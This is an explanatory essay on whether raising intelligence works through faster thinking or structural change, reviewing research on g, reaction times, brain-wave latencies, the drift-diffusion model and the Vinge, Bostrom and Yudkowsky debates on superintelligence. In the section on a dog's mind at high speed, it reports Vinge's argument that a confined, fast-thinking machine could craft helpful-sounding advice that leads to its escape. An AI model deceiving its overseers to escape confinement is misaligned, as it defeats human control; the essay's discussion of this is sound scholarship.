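# Does raising intelligence work by speeding up thought or by changing the structure of the mind?

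## General intelligence, mental speed and how each is measured

Psychologists study differences in human intelligence mostly by comparing people's test scores. People who score higher also tend to do very simple mental tasks faster, such as noticing that a light has come on. The link is modest, and researchers disagree about why it exists. Some think fast processing makes people more intelligent. Others think some property of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent, in which case speeding up thought might do little for intelligence. A similar question arises for AI systems, since engineers can run an existing system faster or build a different one.

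Suppose a drug cuts someone's average reaction time by 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). To find out whether it has made them more intelligent, researchers need a measure of intelligence that is separate from the reaction time, and a way to tell which part of the reaction became shorter. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) examined a question of this kind in volunteers who absorbed nicotine through the skin.

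### General intelligence and the IQ scale

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one falls as the other rises. Correlations between mental tests are positive. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found this pattern of positive correlations in all of them, including studies by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor.

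General intelligence, or g, is the factor that accounts for these positive correlations. To measure it, a researcher gives a large group of people a varied set of tests, puts the scores on a common scale and correlates every pair of tests. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how widely people differ. This sum is called the first principal component, and a person's value on it is their g score.

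The size of g depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variance. For ten tests that correlate at one third, the share is 40 percent, about what Carroll found in real sets of tests. For ten uncorrelated tests it is 10 percent, the same as a single test's share. Deary and colleagues reject the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that the g factor was a necessary product of the method, and the arithmetic supports them. The procedure always produces a first component, but a large one on which every test counts positively appears only if the tests correlate.

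Part of the remaining variance arises because some people are especially good in one domain, such as memory or verbal tests, or at one particular test. Measurement error and good or bad days also contribute.

Deary and colleagues say that nobody knows what g stands for. It may be a real attribute of people that causes their test scores, or it may be a summary calculated from those scores, like an average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes both interpretations and notes that most statistical models of intelligence assume that g is a cause.

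Test publishers usually convert raw scores to the IQ scale, on which the average is 100 and one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. If a treated group gains 0.2 standard deviations more than a control group, it has gained 3 more IQ points. The scale compares people with a reference group and has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20 percent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

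Tests differ in how much they depend on what a person has learned. Vocabulary and general knowledge tests draw on acquired knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence, and average scores on them stay fairly stable from young adulthood into old age. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems that do not depend on learned knowledge. Psychologists usually measure it with matrix puzzles, in which a person works out the rules behind a grid of patterns and picks the missing piece. Average scores on these puzzles fall between young or middle adulthood and old age. Matrix scores correlate strongly with the general factor, g, so researchers who cannot give a full set of tests often use a matrix test alone to estimate it.

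Many full test batteries also contain timed tests of simple operations, so their overall scores partly reflect speed. A drug that only made people quicker could therefore raise their scores a little without changing their reasoning.

Working memory capacity is how much information a person can hold and work on at once. In one common test, the examiner reads out increasingly long strings of digits and the person repeats each one backwards. In another, the examiner reads a mixed string such as "T, 9, A, 3", and the person gives back the numbers in order and then the letters. Both tests measure how much a person can handle, with the examiner setting the pace of presentation and no extra points for a quick reply. Harder matrix puzzles also use this capacity, since a person may have to remember one rule while looking for the next. Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019), in *Validating Test Score Interpretations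 Using Time Information*, describe an account in which errors become more likely once such a puzzle pushes working memory to its limit.

### What people do in tests of speed

Processing speed is how fast a person carries out simple mental operations, but researchers measure it with several tasks that place quite different demands on people. A Scottish study of ageing, described in *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936* (Deary, Gow and colleagues, 2007), tested 1,091 people aged about 70 and used many of these tasks.

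Simple reaction time is the most basic measure. The person rests a finger on a key, waits between one and three seconds for a zero to appear on a small screen, and presses as fast as possible. The score is the average over 20 trials. For choice reaction time, the person rests four fingers on four keys, sees a number from 1 to 4, and presses the matching key. In the Hick task, a version with up to eight lights, average reaction time follows a + b log₂(n), where n is the number of possible lights, so each doubling of n adds the same amount of time, b.

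Inspection time measures how briefly a person can see two lines and still tell which is longer. Two vertical lines appear, one twice as long as the other, and a jumble of lines then covers them. The person indicates which line was longer and may take as long as they like to answer. In the Scottish study, the lines stayed visible for between 6 and 200 milliseconds. Almost everyone gets the long exposures right and has to guess at the shortest ones.

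In the Sternberg memory-scanning task, a person memorises a short set of digits, waits about two seconds, sees a single digit and presses one of two keys to show whether it was in the set. Reaction times grow steadily with the size of the set. Someone who takes 480 milliseconds with one digit, 560 with three and 640 with five needs 40 milliseconds for each extra digit. Saul Sternberg, who devised the task, took this slope to be the time needed to check one item in memory. Extending the line back to zero digits gives 440 milliseconds, which on his account covers everything else, such as seeing the digit and pressing the key. Jungeblut, Hagemann and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies*, explain that the slope is hard to measure well because it behaves like a difference between two scores, and differences are less reliable than averages.

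Timed coding tests need only pencil and paper. The person has a key that pairs each digit with a symbol and fills in as many symbols as possible in two minutes. In symbol search, a related test, the person scans rows of symbols for either of two targets. These tests are quick to give, but a person who remembers the code or writes fast will score well for reasons other than mental speed. *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing* raises this objection to coding tests and extends it to reaction times, because they depend on movement. It uses inspection time instead.

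The last measure, P3 latency, comes from the brain's electrical activity. Electrodes on the scalp record this activity while a person does a simple task, such as watching a stream of letters and responding to a rare X. Researchers average the recordings over many trials so that activity unrelated to the task cancels out. This leaves a large positive wave, the P3, which often peaks about 300 milliseconds after the letter appears. The P3 latency is the time from when the letter appears to that peak. Many researchers treat it as the time a person needs to evaluate and classify what they saw, excluding the time needed to move. In *On the Relationship between P3 Latency and Mental Ability*, Kapanci, Merks and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier review's caution that when people respond quickly, delays in choosing the response can also shift the P3.

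### What goes into a reaction time

A person can shorten their reaction time simply by being less careful. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options, separates this from other causes. It treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence wanders up and down, drifting on average towards the correct answer, until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then gives the answer that belongs to that boundary. The model has three main parameters:

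- Drift rate (ν) is how fast evidence for an answer accumulates. It depends on the person and also on how clear the stimulus is.
- Boundary separation (α) is the distance between the two boundaries. A cautious person sets them far apart, collects more evidence, and makes fewer errors but answers later.
- Non-decision time (τ) covers everything outside the decision itself, mainly taking in the stimulus and making the movement.

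Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give the equations for a simple version, in which the person has no bias towards either answer and the parameters stay the same from trial to trial. With q = e^(−αν):

share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + q)

mean reaction time = τ + (α / 2ν) × (1 − q) / (1 + q)

*The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) gives typical parameter values. Rescaled to fit these equations, they are a drift rate of 2.23, a boundary separation of 1.25 and a non-decision time of 435 milliseconds. With these values, the average reaction time is 683 milliseconds, of which the decision takes 248. A change in any one of the three parameters could produce the 50-millisecond reduction caused by the drug in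 the example above.

| What changes | Mean reaction time | Standard deviation of reaction times | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no drug) | 683 ms | 181 ms | 94.2% |
| Non-decision time falls from 435 to 385 ms | 633 ms | 181 ms | 94.2% |
| Boundary separation falls from 1.25 to 1.06 | 633 ms | 148 ms | 91.5% |
| Drift rate rises from 2.23 to 3.02 | 633 ms | 134 ms | 97.8% |

The average reaction time alone cannot distinguish the last three rows. In the second row, the person might just press the key faster, a possibility that Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull raise for nicotine in *Prompt but inefficient*. In the third, the person is less careful and makes nearly 50% more errors. The person gathers evidence faster only in the fourth row, and that change is closest to what most people mean by faster thinking. Researchers can estimate the parameters from the data because the spread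 of reaction times and the error rate differ between the rows.

In practice, more than one parameter can change at once. Reinhartz, Strobach and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed*, found that all three changed when people practised quick matching tasks for four weeks.

The model also applies only to easy decisions that people make quickly, and does not describe how someone works through a hard matrix puzzle. On harder tasks, it matters whether a comparison is within one person or between people. Engelhardt and Goldhammer point out that a person who works faster becomes less accurate, whereas the faster people in a group may be more or less accurate than the others, depending on the task. A finding that quick people score well therefore cannot be used to predict what happens when one person hurries.

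### How far the measures of speed agree

Measures of mental speed agree only partially. If they all reflected a single speed, people who were fast on one would be fast on the others. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* compares inspection time with the speed of mental rotation, measured by how much longer a person takes for each extra degree they must turn an object in their mind. The correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a weak link, but a strong one looks unlikely.

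Reaction times and P3 latencies are also only loosely related. Kapanci and colleagues measured both in 110 students on three versions of a letter-detection task. All nine correlations between the two measures were positive, but only four were statistically significant. Even P3 latencies were inconsistent across versions, as those in the easiest version, where every letter was a target, did not correlate significantly with those in the harder two.

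Jungeblut and colleagues found that reaction times in the Sternberg task rose steadily as the set grew from one digit to three and then five. P3 latencies were longer for the two larger sets than for a single digit, but did not show the same steady rise. The researchers concluded that the two measures do not capture the same mental process in this task. Other studies they review found moderate correlations between reaction times and the timing of brain waves, some around 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 means that the two measures share only a quarter of their variance, so a drug could shorten a person's choice reaction time without much change in their inspection time or P3 latency.

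## The difference between a faster mind and a differently built one

A drug that shortens reaction times might speed up one mental process, several, or all of them. Each possibility would affect intelligence differently, so each needs its own name.

In a uniform speed-up, every mental process, including forgetting, runs faster by the same factor, and nothing else changes. In a partial speed-up, some processes speed up more than others. For example, if thinking sped up and forgetting did not, a person could do more with a piece of information before losing it. A structural change alters cognitive structure, meaning the mind's components, capacities, wiring and basic procedures. Room for two more items in working memory would be a structural change even if every mental operation took as long as before.

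In the drift-diffusion model, speeding up every mental process has a different effect from raising the drift rate alone. If the person in the earlier example had taken no drug but every process in their head ran twice as fast, evidence and noise would both build up at twice the rate, provided the noise comes from inside the head and not from the stimulus. The average time would halve, from 683 to about 340 milliseconds, and accuracy would stay the same. Raising the drift rate alone also makes the person more accurate, because evidence then builds up faster relative to the noise.

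### Four things called architecture

People who think a better mind needs more than speed often say it needs a better architecture. They use "architecture" to mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What it covers | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mechanisms | The basic machinery for storing, finding and using information, whatever the person is thinking about | A new specialised system for engineering, like the one people have for vision |
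| Capacities | How much the machinery can hold or handle | Working memory for eight items instead of four |
| Wiring | Which parts connect to which, and how strongly | More connections between two brain regions |
| Learned strategies and knowledge | What a person has picked up from teaching or experience | Learning long division |

Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist, used "architecture" to mean the mechanisms that stay the same while their contents change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in an introduction to transhumanism, separates some of the word's other meanings. He thinks larger or better connected networks of neurons might give people some new kinds of intelligence, while others might require completely reorganising the mind or adding new layers on top of the old ones.

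Cognitive structure covers mechanisms, capacities and wiring, but not learned strategies and knowledge. The boundary is not sharp, since learning also changes the connections between neurons. As a workable test, an ability counts as learned if a person could acquire it through teaching or experience, with the brain they already have. In a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) argues that a gifted child from ancient Rome who grew up today could do what people today can do, because the Romans lacked only our knowledge and concepts. He expects that no amount of education would make a person today as capable as a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field.

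### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished speed from structure while asking whether people could safely confine a machine more intelligent than themselves. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years of thinking time in which to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman and thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog before speeding it up.

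The fast dog is a uniform speed-up, and the rewired dog is a structural change plus a uniform speed-up. Vinge gives no argument that the fast dog would fail and relies on readers to find it obvious. The fast dog does seem likely to fail, since a dog makes no progress on long division in its first ten years and another thousand would probably not help. Vinge also writes in a magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would reach that point in a few years of clock time.

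Anders Sandberg (1997), who discussed sped-up dogs with Bostrom on a mailing list, distinguishes the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He says speeding up a mind improves only the second. This is true of a sped-up dog but too strict for people. A chess player usually finds a better move in ten minutes than in ten seconds, so a faster player with the same time on the clock would play better chess. Speed improves solutions whenever a mind already has a method that makes progress with more time, and a dog has no such method for long division.

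Bostrom (2014) makes a similar division in *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-hour afternoon would contain about four and a half years of thinking, enough for a PhD thesis. Bostrom writes that a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours, although from table height it would be closer to one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom adds a collective form, made up of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares improving speed to baking the same cake faster, improving quality to baking better cakes, and the collective form to baking more cakes.

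Bostrom concedes that quality is a murky idea but supports it with two kinds of evidence. The first is the difference between people and other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, yet these animals have no complex language and little ability to plan far ahead. People in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have these abilities, so large societies cannot fully explain them either. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from how the human brain is built. The second is that some people have a narrow deficit in an otherwise normal mind. People born with amusia, for instance, cannot recognise simple tunes, which suggests that this ability needs specialised circuits as well as general processing power.

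The animal comparison is more relevant to general intelligence than amusia, which concerns a single skill, but it is less certain because it depends on rough estimates of what different brains can compute. Neither does much to explain why one healthy adult scores higher than another, since healthy adults all have broadly the same brain design.

### The argument that quality is only speed

An objection from the theory of computation threatens the whole distinction. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following simple rules, and a universal one can run any program. The objection goes as follows:

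1. A person of normal intelligence with enough paper, time and patience can do by hand whatever a universal Turing machine does.
2. Everything a brain does is a computation that some Turing machine could carry out.
3. The same is true of a superintelligence, provided it is finite.
4. A person with the right program could therefore reproduce everything a superintelligence does, one step at a time.
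5. If that person ran fast enough, they would finish just as soon.
6. A difference in quality is therefore only a difference in speed.

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) reasons that a person who thought fast enough could match a superintelligence. He relies on Church's thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can, and assumes that the physicist Roger Penrose is wrong to deny that brains are computable. He does not conclude that quality is only speed. In a post the following year, he wrote that people could in principle do whatever a superintelligence does, but that "qualitatively superior" may still be the least misleading description of it.

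He extended the reasoning to dogs. In his thought experiment, someone trains twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine in response to coloured lights, copies their brains into an enormous computer, and has them run a program for genius. When one poodle gets bored and makes a mistake, the others outvote it. This example makes the conclusion hard to accept. If the argument worked, dogs and people would also differ only in speed, and no minds would differ in quality.

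One reply is that nobody has unlimited time. Bostrom's introduction to transhumanism gives estimates of the human brain's processing power from 10^14 to 10^17 instructions a second. Someone carrying out one instruction a second by hand would need about 3 million years to reproduce one second of thought at the lower estimate, and 3 billion years at the higher. Working a million times faster, they would still need about three years at the lower estimate.

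Mistakes would add to the problem. If each poodle independently got 5% of steps wrong, at least ten of the twenty would get the same step wrong about once in 90 million steps, or more than a million failed votes in one simulated second. A larger pack would solve this, and a defender of the argument can stipulate more time. The reply about time therefore shows that the argument has no practical use, but it doesn't refute its logic.

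The other reply came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who answered Bostrom's poodle example by saying that the program would be superintelligent, whoever or whatever carried out its steps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) developed this point with the example of a person who cannot understand linear algebra, the mathematics of systems of linear equations. If this person were immortal and never bored, they could use an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still would not, because their own brain would contain no representations suited to working with it.

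Yudkowsky notes that this resembles a standard reply to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands.

The person with the tape produces von Neumann's answers, but those answers depend on the program. With a program for an average student, the same person working at the same speed would produce an average student's answers. So even someone who cares only about results, and not about where the understanding is, would be wrong to attribute the answers to speed alone, because the program is a new structure.

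Bostrom guessed that a program for general intelligence might be short enough for a person to memorise. A person would then have less need for paper, but someone would still have to find the program. Someone with no idea what it looked like could try every possible program in turn, but that search soon becomes too large for even very fast machines.

### A search that speed cannot rescue

Suppose a puzzle has n buttons and n lamps. Each button flips a particular set of lamps, turning on those that were off and turning off those that were on. The aim is to turn every lamp off. Pressing a button twice has no effect, so there are 2^n combinations, and a solver with no better idea can try them all. A solver who knows linear algebra can write one equation for each lamp and eliminate the unknowns one by one, which takes roughly n³ steps.

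The table counts each combination as one step. The standard machine does a billion steps a second.

| Buttons | Every combination, standard machine | Every combination, machine 1,000 times faster | Elimination, standard machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1.1 seconds | 0.06 milliseconds |
| 50 | 13 days | 19 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years | 1 millisecond |

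The faster machine solves a 50-button puzzle in about the time the standard machine takes to solve a 40-button one, and each further doubling of speed adds just one button. The extra speed divides every solving time by 1,000, whereas the better method divides it by 17 million for 40 buttons and by 9 billion for 50. For puzzles with two to nine buttons, however, trying every combination takes fewer steps than the better method.

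The comparison shows how much a method can matter, but a better method need not come from a structural change. A student who learns linear algebra at university keeps the same mechanisms and capacities. Yudkowsky says some people probably cannot learn it at all. If he is right, they would need a structural change to use the faster method themselves, but he offers no evidence for the claim.

Speed can also help a mind find better methods. Bostrom wrote in his 1998 post that superior processing power would let a superintelligence quickly find better rules of thumb and concepts. A person who thought 1,000 times faster might work out elimination in about a day instead of three years, though the fast dog presumably never would.

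Some problems have no shortcut. If a lock has n switches, opens at only one setting and gives no hint when a setting is wrong, every solver has to try the settings one by one, and only speed helps. Yudkowsky describes an argument that most interesting problems are like this, so exponentially more computing power produces only a linear gain in performance. He presents it as the case for expecting self-improving AI systems to stall, a view he does not share.

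### The view that only the resources improve

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" accept that machines could far outperform people but deny that this would involve a new kind of thinking. The advantages people usually list for machines are faster processing, larger memories and the ability to share knowledge instantly between copies. On this view, these give a mind better resources without changing its architecture.

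Whether the critic is right depends partly on what they mean by architecture. If they mean fixed mechanisms, a mind with a much larger working memory could have the same architecture as ours, though the added capacity would still be a structural change. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work through slowly, because they can hold only four or five items in mind at once. He also expects machines to gain new specialised systems for fields such as engineering and business strategy, like the ones people have for vision and language. These systems would add new mechanisms as well as better resources.

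The critics also argue that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so no thought could be beyond human reach. In Yudkowsky's example, explanation fails for the person with the paper tape. The two sides therefore disagree on two questions that thought experiments cannot settle: whether such people exist, and whether the best human minds would be in the same position when faced with something harder than linear algebra.

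### Telling the changes apart

Speed and structure also affect each other. Bostrom points out that signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second. If a signal must cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain cannot be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres. Signals that travelled twice as fast would allow eight times the volume with the same delay, so a gain in speed can make room for a larger structure. Bostrom also argues that, over longer periods, any form of superintelligence could develop the technology to create the others, so a fast mind could eventually build a better one.

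Tests can still separate some of the possibilities. Someone whose mind had sped up uniformly would approach a matrix puzzle as before, making the same false starts and running into the same memory limits, only sooner. With no time limit, their score should stay the same unless they used the time saved to keep trying. A clear rise in untimed scores would therefore point to a partial speed-up, a structural change or something learned. A rise in timed scores is much harder to interpret, because any of these changes or a uniform speed-up could produce it.

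## The argument that faster processing causes higher intelligence

Supporters of the mental speed theory believe that some people score higher on intelligence tests because they think faster. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen used the theory to explain why people differ in general intelligence. Timothy Salthouse, a psychologist who studies ageing, used a version of it to explain why memory and reasoning decline in later life. *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive* (Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) compares mental speed in this theory to a computer's clock speed, the number of operations its processor can perform each second.

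### From quick steps to hard problems

The argument goes as follows:

1. Solving a hard problem takes many elementary steps, such as taking in a symbol or retrieving something from memory.
2. A person has to finish these steps before time runs out or the results of the early steps fade.
3. Someone whose steps take less time completes more of them before that happens.
4. Faster people can therefore solve harder problems.

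According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, a paper on tests of clerical speed, Jensen applied this reasoning to the g factor and proposed that the speed of elementary processes contributes to it. Tests that look different may rely on the same elementary steps. A person who performs those steps quickly would then do a little better on all the tests, and the test scores would correlate.

Salthouse described two ways slow steps could harm thinking. In his limited-time mechanism, the early steps use up so much of the available time that little remains for the later ones. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* gives the example of a listener who spends most of a conversation making out the words and has too little time left to consider what they imply. In his simultaneity mechanism, the early results have faded by the time the later steps finish, so the person never has all the information in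 mind at once. *Time for a Systems Biological Approach to Cognitive Aging?* explains that Salthouse thought the two mechanisms together underlie the decline in older adults.

The two mechanisms respond differently to a uniform speed-up. Suppose a person works out a result that fades after 2 seconds, and each further step takes 400 milliseconds. Five steps fit into the 2 seconds. If each step takes 320 milliseconds, six fit, and the person can solve a problem that needs six steps. If the result fades faster by the same factor, it lasts only 1.6 seconds, and five steps fit again. The table adds a 10-second limit set by someone else, such as an examiner.

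| Change | Time per step | Time until the result fades | Steps before it fades | Steps in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 ms | 2 s | 5 | 25 |
| Partial speed-up (steps only) | 320 ms | 2 s | 6 | 31 |
| Uniform speed-up (steps and fading) | 320 ms | 1.6 s | 5 | 31 |
| Slower fading only | 400 ms | 2.5 s | 6 | 25 |

Speeding up every mental process equally, including forgetting, helps a person meet an outside deadline but doesn't let them complete more steps before information fades. The simultaneity mechanism therefore requires thinking to speed up more than forgetting, which itself changes how the parts of the mind relate to one another. Likewise, if an older person's forgetting slowed as much as their thinking, they would complete as many steps before information faded as they did when younger.

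In the last row, the person thinks no faster than at the start, but their memory lasts a quarter longer, so they also complete six steps. This mechanism depends on how long a result lasts relative to how long a step takes. Even if we found that people who complete more steps solve harder problems, we would not know from this whether they complete more steps because they think faster or because their memory lasts longer.

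People can also keep a result in mind by silently repeating it. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* mentions an argument that speed increases working memory capacity because processing and rehearsal compete for the same time. If each item lasts 2 seconds and takes 400 milliseconds to refresh, a person can keep five items in mind. A uniform speed-up shortens both times by the same proportion, so the limit is again five.

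### How strongly speed and intelligence correlate

Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The correlations with g ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to about −0.40 for reaction time with eight choices, and are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. *The Construct Validity of Intellect and Openness as Distinct Aspects of Personality* gives an average correlation of −0.24 across various measures of speed. At that correlation, people one standard deviation faster than average would score about 3.6 IQ points above average.

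Inspection time correlates somewhat more strongly with intelligence. Tsukahara and colleagues give an average correlation of −0.3, which rises to about −0.5 after corrections for flaws in the studies. Ted Nettelbeck and a colleague found a correlation of about −0.9 in 1976, but early inspection-time studies used small samples with an artificially wide range of ability.

Reaction time correlates more strongly with intelligence as tasks become more complex, which fits the theory, since differences in the time per step add up over more steps. Larson (1989) describes an earlier study, which Jensen co-authored, in which the time a task took correlated 0.94 with the size of the gap between groups of different ability. Larson takes such findings to mean that g has little to do with speed in general and more to do with speed or efficiency in handling a lot of information.

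The theory fits less well with the finding that, in the Hick task, average reaction times correlate more strongly with test scores than the slope b does. The slope is the time each doubling of the choices adds, so it should measure the speed of the extra steps more directly than the average does. The finding is only weak evidence against the theory, because slopes are hard to measure reliably.

By far the largest correlation comes from measurements of brain waves. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn tested 122 adults aged 18 to 60 for *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (2017). In two sessions about eight months apart, participants did a version of the Hick task, the Sternberg task and a letter-matching task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. They took a broad set of intelligence tests between the two sessions.

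More intelligent participants reacted faster, with a correlation of 0.43 between reaction speed and g. The researchers also timed five brain waves. Two early waves peaked roughly 90 to 140 milliseconds after the stimulus, and three later ones, including the P3, at roughly 205 to 415 milliseconds. The latency of the later waves correlated with g at −0.89, or about 80% of the variance. The latency of the early waves correlated with g at +0.33, so these waves came slightly later in more intelligent people.

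The figure of −0.89 is a statistical model's estimate of what the correlation would be with almost no measurement error, based only on what the wave timings had in common across tasks and sessions. The correction was large, since the model accounted for only 46% to 66% of the variance in the individual measurements of the later waves. One of the two main measures of the model's fit also fell below the researchers' own threshold, and they relied on the more favourable one. Still, the correlation stayed strong when they corrected for age (−0.89), used only tests of fluid reasoning (−0.83) or fitted a simpler model (−0.78). The true correlation is probably strong, but a sample of 122 people is too small to estimate it precisely.

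The difference between early and later waves matters more for the theory than the exact size of the correlation. If intelligent people's brains ran faster throughout, the early waves should also come sooner. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the advantage lies in higher-order processing, not in a property of the whole brain. They suggest that people who suppress irrelevant information quickly can update their working memory more efficiently, which raises both its capacity and their intelligence. On this account, only part of the brain's processing would be faster. However, the measurements of the early waves were even less reliable, so the +0.33 is weaker evidence than the −0.89.

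In the study's first session, the average reaction time with four choices was 477 milliseconds, and someone one standard deviation faster would have taken 395, or 17% less. In the fading example, cutting the time per step by 17% leaves just enough time for a sixth step. Ordinary differences in speed could matter, then, if elementary steps vary between people as much as whole reaction times do and fading does not vary with them.

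### Children who become faster

Children process information faster and reason better as they grow up. Fry and Hale (1996), in *Processing Speed, Working Memory, and Fluid Intelligence*, tested processing speed, working memory and fluid reasoning in 214 people aged 7 to 19. In their statistical model, nearly three quarters of the improvement in working memory with age was mediated by processing speed, and almost half of the improvement in fluid reasoning was mediated by speed and working memory. They called this a developmental cascade, in which children first become faster, then hold more in mind, and so reason better.

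A model like this cannot show which change came first, because it compares children of different ages. Children's feet also grow between 7 and 19, so if the model included shoe size, it might appear to explain part of the improvement in reasoning. Fry and Hale controlled for age and still found that faster people had larger working memories, which partly answers this worry.

It is better to follow the same children over time. In *Longitudinal evidence linking processing speed to the development of reasoning*, Kail, Lervag and Hulme (2016) tested 277 children, aged 6 to 13, three times over two and a half years. They measured speed with two standard tests, Visual Matching and Cross Out, working memory with five span tasks, and reasoning with matrix puzzles. An earlier study by Andreas Demetriou and colleagues measured speed by how quickly participants named words, digits or shapes, which may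 depend partly on brain circuits that children need to learn to read.

Kail and colleagues found consistent evidence of a direct link from processing speed to reasoning. Their evidence was inconsistent for an indirect link, in which speed improves working memory, which in turn improves reasoning. They concluded that speed may limit the development of reasoning directly and perhaps also indirectly.

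These results support the general theory but not the simultaneity mechanism. If faster processing helped children reason by letting them finish each step before earlier results faded, faster children should also do better on span tasks, and the indirect link should be the dependable one. A direct link fits the limited-time mechanism better, but it would also appear if something else that matures in childhood, such as attention, improved both speed and reasoning.

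Speed might also not be the first step in the cascade. *The Effect of Schooling on Basic Cognition in Selected Nordic Countries* cites an interpretation in which maturing brain structures improve processing. If this maturation improves reasoning only by making children faster, anything else that makes them equally fast should help just as much, but if it also improves reasoning in other ways, speed alone would bring only part of the benefit.

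### Other explanations of the correlation

Part of the correlation may come from time limits on the tests. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* points out that many studies in this field used timed reasoning tests. Scores on such tests partly reflect speed, so they will correlate with other measures of speed even if quick people reason no better.

Higher intelligence could also cause faster processing. People who are good at something usually become fast at it, because practice makes parts of the task automatic. Engelhardt and Goldhammer cite research in which chess experts were four times as fast as novices on a visual chess task. That speed presumably came from learning chess and was not what made them experts. This is less of a problem for tests of reaction to a light, which hardly anyone practises, than for tests with letters and digits.

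A third factor might make people both faster and more intelligent. In the common-cause account, this factor is a property of the brain, such as the quality of its wiring. Tsukahara and colleagues instead propose attention control, the ability to focus on a task and stay focused. In an inspection time test, someone whose mind wanders for a moment misses the lines. In a large set of tests, they found that attention control statistically explained the correlation of inspection time with both fluid reasoning and working memory capacity. People with poorer attention control or longer inspection times also lost more accuracy on a task that required sustained attention. Other measures of processing speed did not predict this loss.

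Tsukahara and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fox and colleagues in which 25 people did an inspection time test while repeating speech they heard. When participants were told to concentrate on the speech, the more intelligent ones did worse on the inspection time test than the others. This is hard to explain if the test measures a fixed speed of taking in information, although the sample was very small. In *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* (2001), Nettelbeck himself no longer held that the test measures the speed of a single mechanism, but he wrote that it does capture low-level processes that contribute to intelligence.

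Attention might also explain why people's slowest responses are the most closely related to their intelligence. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combines 23 datasets from 3,767 people. The correlation between reaction time and cognitive ability was −0.18 for people's fastest responses, −0.28 for average ones and −0.33 for the slowest. If intelligence depended on how fast a person can think, one might expect the fastest responses to show the strongest correlation. Slow responses often come from lapses of attention, which would favour the attention account.

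Supporters of the speed theory have a reply based on the drift-diffusion model. In the earlier example, a higher drift rate reduced both the average and the spread of reaction times. Very fast responses consist mostly of non-decision time, which a higher drift rate does not shorten, so slow responses improve much more. If intelligent people have higher drift rates, their advantage should be largest in their slowest responses, even if nobody's attention ever lapses. The pattern is therefore compatible with both accounts.

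None of these studies made anyone faster, so experiments that did are particularly important evidence. In the nicotine experiment, for example, reaction times fell but intelligence scores did not change significantly.

### When higher scorers take longer

In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed data from 1,176 young adults who had taken a test of 24 matrix puzzles, arranged from easy to hard, with no time limit. People who solved more puzzles also took longer over the ones they got right, with a correlation of 0.72. If faster thinking makes people more intelligent, one might instead expect intelligent people to solve hard problems sooner.

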